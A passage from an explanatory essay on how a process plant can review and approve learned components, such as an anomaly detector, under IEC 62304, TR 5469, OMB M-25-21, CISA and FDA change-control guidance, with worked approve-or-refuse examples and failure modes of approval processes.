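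The request also has to identify the component. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has rules for *software of unknown provenance*. This means generally available software that nobody developed for the medical device, or older software without adequate development records. Nearly every package from a public registry fits this description. Under the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, a manufacturer has to:

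- record the name, manufacturer and exact version of each such item
- specify what the item must do, how well, and what hardware and software it needs
- check the publisher's list of known faults for any that could lead to a hazard
- plan how to evaluate updates, fixes and the end of support

The standard grades software from A (least) to C (most) by the harm it could contribute to, and the specification and the fault check apply only to grades B and C. IEC has been working on a second edition, so manufacturers should check which edition their regulator accepts.

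These rules allow packages of unknown origin, but the manufacturer has to decide what it needs from the package and take responsibility for using it. This is harder for a learned component. The plant should record the checksum of the model inside the package as well as the package's name and version, such as "magika 0.6.3". Nobody can list all the files that a neural network will misidentify, so the nearest substitute for a library's list of known bugs is a test on the plant's own documents, with every error written down.

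### How much of the form an AIBOM can fill

Some of this information may already exist in an AI bill of materials. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors extended the SPDX format with 36 fields for models and datasets. From June to September 2024, a team at a large multinational software company compared these fields with documents the company already used. The company's developers had a checklist on its ethics policy, and its legal department had another for each AI-related release.

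| What the team examined | Share that the team could fill |
|---|---|
| Fields in the two checklists, from a completed AIBOM | 100% |
| Fields in the company's existing model cards, from a completed AIBOM | 60% |
| Fields in an AIBOM for somebody else's model, automatically from websites and online services | 40% |

The 60% is the share of a model card that the format has room for, and the 40% is the share that a program could fill in by itself. A plant that buys its models should expect a figure closer to 40%. If that share held for a form with 20 questions, a program would answer eight and somebody would have to find the answers to the other twelve. The checklist result is also less impressive than it looks, because it assumes that somebody has already completed the AIBOM correctly. The paper gives no counts behind the percentages, and its authors helped to develop the format.

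The format also lacked fields on configuration and deployment, which practitioners asked for in separate interviews and which Rajbahadur and colleagues had left for a later version. Without such fields, a detector that only warns an operator could have the same AIBOM as one that closes the valve. The plant can learn from the AIBOM what the model is, but for approval the requester also has to explain what the model will do there.

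### Classification and evidence

The engineers next record the component's technology class and usage level from TR 5469, and the SIL of any safety function it could affect. Requesters have an incentive to choose a low level because it means less work. OMB deals with a similar problem by presuming that certain uses, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and the safety of hazardous chemicals, are high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing. The plant could likewise assume that a component affects safety until the requester shows otherwise.

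Under the memorandum, AI can be classified as high-impact with or without human oversight, which makes sense if the person usually does what the software recommends. Small models aren't exempt, because no system is too simple to count as AI. However, the memorandum's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so an agency could overlook a model like the one in markitdown.

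The evidence then depends on the usage level. One possible scale is:

| Usage level | Evidence for the plant to require |
|---|---|
| D: no effect on the safety function | Proof of separation, and the model's name, version and checksum |
| C: indirect effect | Also a comparison with the best rule, and a test of how operators manage without the component |
| A2: inside the safety system, no automated decisions | Also an analysis of what happens if the component fails without anyone noticing |
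| A1: inside the safety system, can make automated decisions | Everything that IEC 61508 requires at that SIL, further requirements for class II, and the assessor's agreement; refusal for class III |

CISA recommends testing a system first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic equipment that isn't in production, and only then in the plant. If a supplier won't reveal its model, M-25-21 allows an agency to send the model test inputs and observe the outputs, or to give the supplier data and get the results back. That may be enough for a document converter, but for a shutdown function, engineers would have only test results to rely on, and the supplier might have run the tests itself.

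### Review and acceptance of the risk

OMB requires someone within the agency who took no part in developing the AI to review the impact assessment for concerns and gaps. The person who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and has to sign, so a manager cannot later claim that nobody mentioned the problem.

A reviewer from the same organisation may still want the project to succeed. IEC 61508 calls for more independence at higher SILs. An engineer from another department is probably independent enough to review the operator display, but the plant needs an outside assessor for the controller, who should be free to recommend refusal without losing the next contract.

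### Conditions and an expiry date

CISA's advice can be turned into conditions for approval. Operators should be able to turn the AI features off, and the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Data should leave the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. The contract should require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The guidance also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

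An approval at the plant is an exception to its own ban, so the closest precedent for the expiry date is a *waiver* under M-25-21. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system, but only after a written finding that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and has to do the following:

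- report the waiver and its justification to OMB within 30 days
- publish a summary, as far as the law allows
- reassess the waiver after significant changes
- certify every year that it is still valid

Waivers aren't new. According to FAS, a US policy organisation, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also had clear waiver processes.

The yearly certification is a good idea but weaker than an expiry date, because the memorandum sets no limit on renewals. At the plant, an approval should end automatically, and renewing it should require evidence from the past year, such as how many warnings were correct. The engineers should practise running without the component well before the approval ends. Otherwise, they may find on the last day that they can't safely turn it off.

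### Changes agreed in advance

CISA recommends continuously refining models with new data from the plant. Fully reviewing every refinement would soon overload the review process, but without any full reviews, the reviewer's approval would soon cover only an outdated version of the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, describing future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

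The plan has the same basic parts as in the previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). That edition describes them as follows:

1. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on data from more hospitals. It also states whether people or software will make each change.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that the new version has to achieve.
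3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose the plan for a learned component at the plant allows retraining on new logs from the same sensors. The new version has to catch at least as many faults as the approved one on test data not used in training. If it does, the engineers record its checksum and install it; otherwise, they keep the old version. A version that also used a vibration sensor would need a new approval, however well it performed.

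Under the 2024 edition, a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and so does nearly any change to the plan itself. A manufacturer that doesn't follow its plan could face seizure of the device or a court order. The plant has no such powers over a supplier, but it can refuse to add a checksum to the permitted list.

Under the American rules, a company that seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an older one generally has to use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. The plant should likewise compare each retrained model with the original rather than with the previous version. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, a detector that catches 90% of faults could catch only 85% after five updates that each passed.

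*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter which found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans. Perhaps they rarely retrain their models, or find the plans too much work. Either way, the plant shouldn't expect a supplier of industrial software to have one ready.

Other events should reopen the decision whatever the plan allows:

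- somebody changes the weights, the training data or the inference runtime outside the plan
- the plant changes a sensor, a raw material or an operating procedure
- the supplier is sold, moves the model to another server or stops supporting it
- people start using the output for a new purpose
- the component contributes to an accident or a near miss

No list will cover everything, but OMB's definition of a significant modification is a good general test. It covers changes to the AI or its use that would make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading.

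### Request 1: a detector that advises the operator

Suppose a supplier offers an anomaly detector, a small neural network that has learned what normal combinations of pressure, temperature and flow look like. It gives a warning when the current readings differ. In this request, the warning only appears on a screen. (The figures for the detector are invented.)

In the past five years the plant had 20 developing faults, such as blocked filters and sticking valves, and operators noticed many of them late. The requester compared the detector with a rule that gives a warning when the pressure rises by more than 0.05 bar in a minute. With both set to give 12 false warnings a year, the rule would have caught 11 of the 20 faults and the detector would have caught 16.

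The limit on false warnings is essential. CISA recommends comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. The supplier's brochure advertises a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per check, but the detector checks the readings every minute, or 525,600 times a year, which would produce about 526 false warnings. The plant has four faults a year, of which the detector would catch about 3.2. Only one warning in 165 would be real, and operators would soon ignore them all. With 12 false warnings a year, about one warning in five would be real.

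The requester proposes usage level D because the detector runs on a separate computer with a one-way link. The reviewer chooses level C because operators might come to rely on the detector's warnings. The engineers put the technology in class II because they can name methods that control this risk. The detector does not need its own SIL.

The reviewer also finds that the supplier used the same five years of logs to train the detector, so the figure of 16 out of 20 is probably too optimistic. The plant therefore runs the detector for six months without showing its warnings to operators. Only about two faults are likely in that time, which is too few to measure the detection rate, but the trial gives a fair idea of the number of false warnings.

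If the trial goes well, the plant approves the detector for one year on these conditions:

- The existing alarms and the 2.6 bar rule stay as they are.
- The permitted list contains the detector's exact version, and the supplier can't update it remotely.
- The engineers regularly test how operators manage without the warnings.
- The approval is suspended if the 2.6 bar rule acts twice within a year.

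The last condition comes from a short calculation. The pressure currently reaches the limit about once in ten years. If these events are independent, the chance of two or more in one year is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

so two would be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps the operators' attention.

This approval would become a refusal if a better rule, for example one that also uses the flow, caught as many faults as the detector. It would also become a refusal if operators reacted more slowly without the warnings than they did before the trial, or if the supplier insisted on a permanent internet connection and automatic updates.

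### Request 2: the same detector in the shutdown logic

A year later, the production department wants to raise the pressure limit from 2.6 to 2.9 bar to increase output. It proposes connecting the detector to the shutdown controller. The valve would close if the pressure reached 2.9 bar or the detector reported an anomaly.

The classification has changed, although the detector and its AIBOM are the same. If pressure rises as fast as possible, the rule has to act by 2.665 bar to keep the vessel below 3 bar. With a limit of 2.9 bar, the rule would act too late, so the plant would depend on the detector to close the valve in time. The detector would then be part of the safety function, at usage level A1, and would have to meet the SIL 2 target of no more than one failure in 150 demands.

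The evidence that was good enough for advice is now far too weak. The detector caught all four dangerous pressure rises among the 20 faults, but a detector that missed 53% of such rises would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. As with the supplier's earlier network, meeting the SIL 2 target requires at least 448 representative rises without a miss.

False alarms also become more disruptive when the detector triggers shutdowns instead of warnings. An operator can check 12 false warnings a year in a few minutes each, but with 12 false shutdowns of eight hours each, the plant would lose 96 hours of production. The supplier could make the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more real faults.

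| Question | Detector advises the operator | Detector closes the valve, limit at 2.9 bar |
|---|---|---|
| What is the alternative? | A weaker warning rule | Keep the limit at 2.6 bar |
| Usage level | C | A1 |
| What happens if it misses a fault? | The 2.6 bar rule still acts | The vessel may exceed 3 bar |
| What happens after a false alarm? | An operator checks the readings | The plant shuts down |
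| Relevant evidence | 16 of 20 faults, plus a trial | 4 of 4 dangerous rises, with 448 needed |
| Decision | Approve for one year | Refuse |

The two requests are treated differently from the classification step onward, because every later step depends on whether the plant needs the detector to work. If the limit stayed at 2.6 bar and the detector could only close the valve earlier, the request would be back at level C. The plant would probably still refuse it, but the reason would be the cost of false shutdowns.

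To reverse the refusal, the engineers would need many more real pressure rises to check a simulator against and an assessor who accepted a set of requirements for class II technology, such as the unfinished TS 22440. They would also need a better reason than output, such as the discovery of a dangerous reaction at the plant that no pressure rule could stop in time and no other rule could detect.

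### How approval processes fail

There is little hard evidence on how often approval processes fail, so a plant has to watch its own for warning signs.

**Approval becomes routine.** A reviewer who has approved 50 requests in a row may have stopped reading them. But if on average one request in 50 deserves refusal, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving all 50, so the approval rate is a poor measure of care. A better test is to occasionally submit a request with a deliberate mistake, such as test results for the wrong version, and see whether the reviewer notices.

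**Delays encourage undeclared use.** Suppose a reviewer can handle two requests a week on average. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait, including the review, is

1 / (2 − requests per week)

in weeks. At one request a week this is one week, at 1.5 it is two, and at 1.8 it is five. A developer with a deadline might copy a small model into the source code instead of waiting, and scanners are bad at finding such models. Hiring a second reviewer helps, and so does dealing with similar requests together. OMB recommends streamlining approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. It also exempts pilot projects of limited size and duration from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. A pilot at the plant should take place outside production, because a small trial in a shutdown controller can still cause an accident.

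Exceptions become permanent. After three years, the people who approved the detector and the operators who knew how to manage without it may have left. Renewing the approval is then easier than asking whether the plant still needs the detector. Requiring a different reviewer for each renewal would help a little. The plant could also require a replacement plan at the third renewal, so that keeping the detector takes as much effort as removing it.

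**Updates change the approved model.** A checksum catches a new model file on the plant's own computer, but not a new model on a remote server, a changed warning threshold in a settings file, or a change in the plant that makes the old model less accurate. The engineers can send a remote service the same 100 test inputs every day and compare the outputs. This detects large changes but could miss one that affects only unusual inputs, which matter most for safety. A service whose supplier won't commit to a fixed version is therefore a bad candidate for approval at any level except D.

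### A strict ban or case-by-case approval

The best argument for a strict ban is that an approval process has to be right every time. Suppose the plant receives 20 requests in ten years, five of which it should refuse, and a good reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. The chance that at least one bad component gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A ban avoids these mistakes, at least for the components that people declare. It also protects reviewers from pressure by a production manager who wants a component approved. A ban has little downside where learned components offer little benefit, as in the shutdown controller.

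The strongest argument for case-by-case approval is that a ban stays in force after the reasons for it have disappeared. A permanent ban on programmable controllers in the 1980s, for example, would have prevented the plant from using the one it now relies on. A ban also treats a file-type model on a separate computer the same as a neural network that operates the valve. If developers find the rule unreasonable, they may hide components or label them as calibration. If the plant banned the advisory detector, its operators would also miss some faults they could have corrected early.

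The plant can use both a ban and case-by-case approval. A ban suits the controller, the shutdown command and the software that decides who may change the pressure limit, because a short rule is enough for each and a mistake could disable the protection. Case-by-case approval suits the display and other software outside the safety function, where the benefits vary more and most mistakes are easier to correct.

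Even the ban should have a review date. Microsoft's decision record 0004 is a useful model because it gives the reasons for excluding learned components from policy decisions, so someone can later check whether those reasons still hold. The plant could record three reasons: the rule works, nobody can trace the weights to requirements, and there are too few dangerous pressure rises to test a network. Someone other than the supplier should check all three every few years. A better neural-network verifier might weaken the second reason, but it would not justify lifting the ban while the rule still works.
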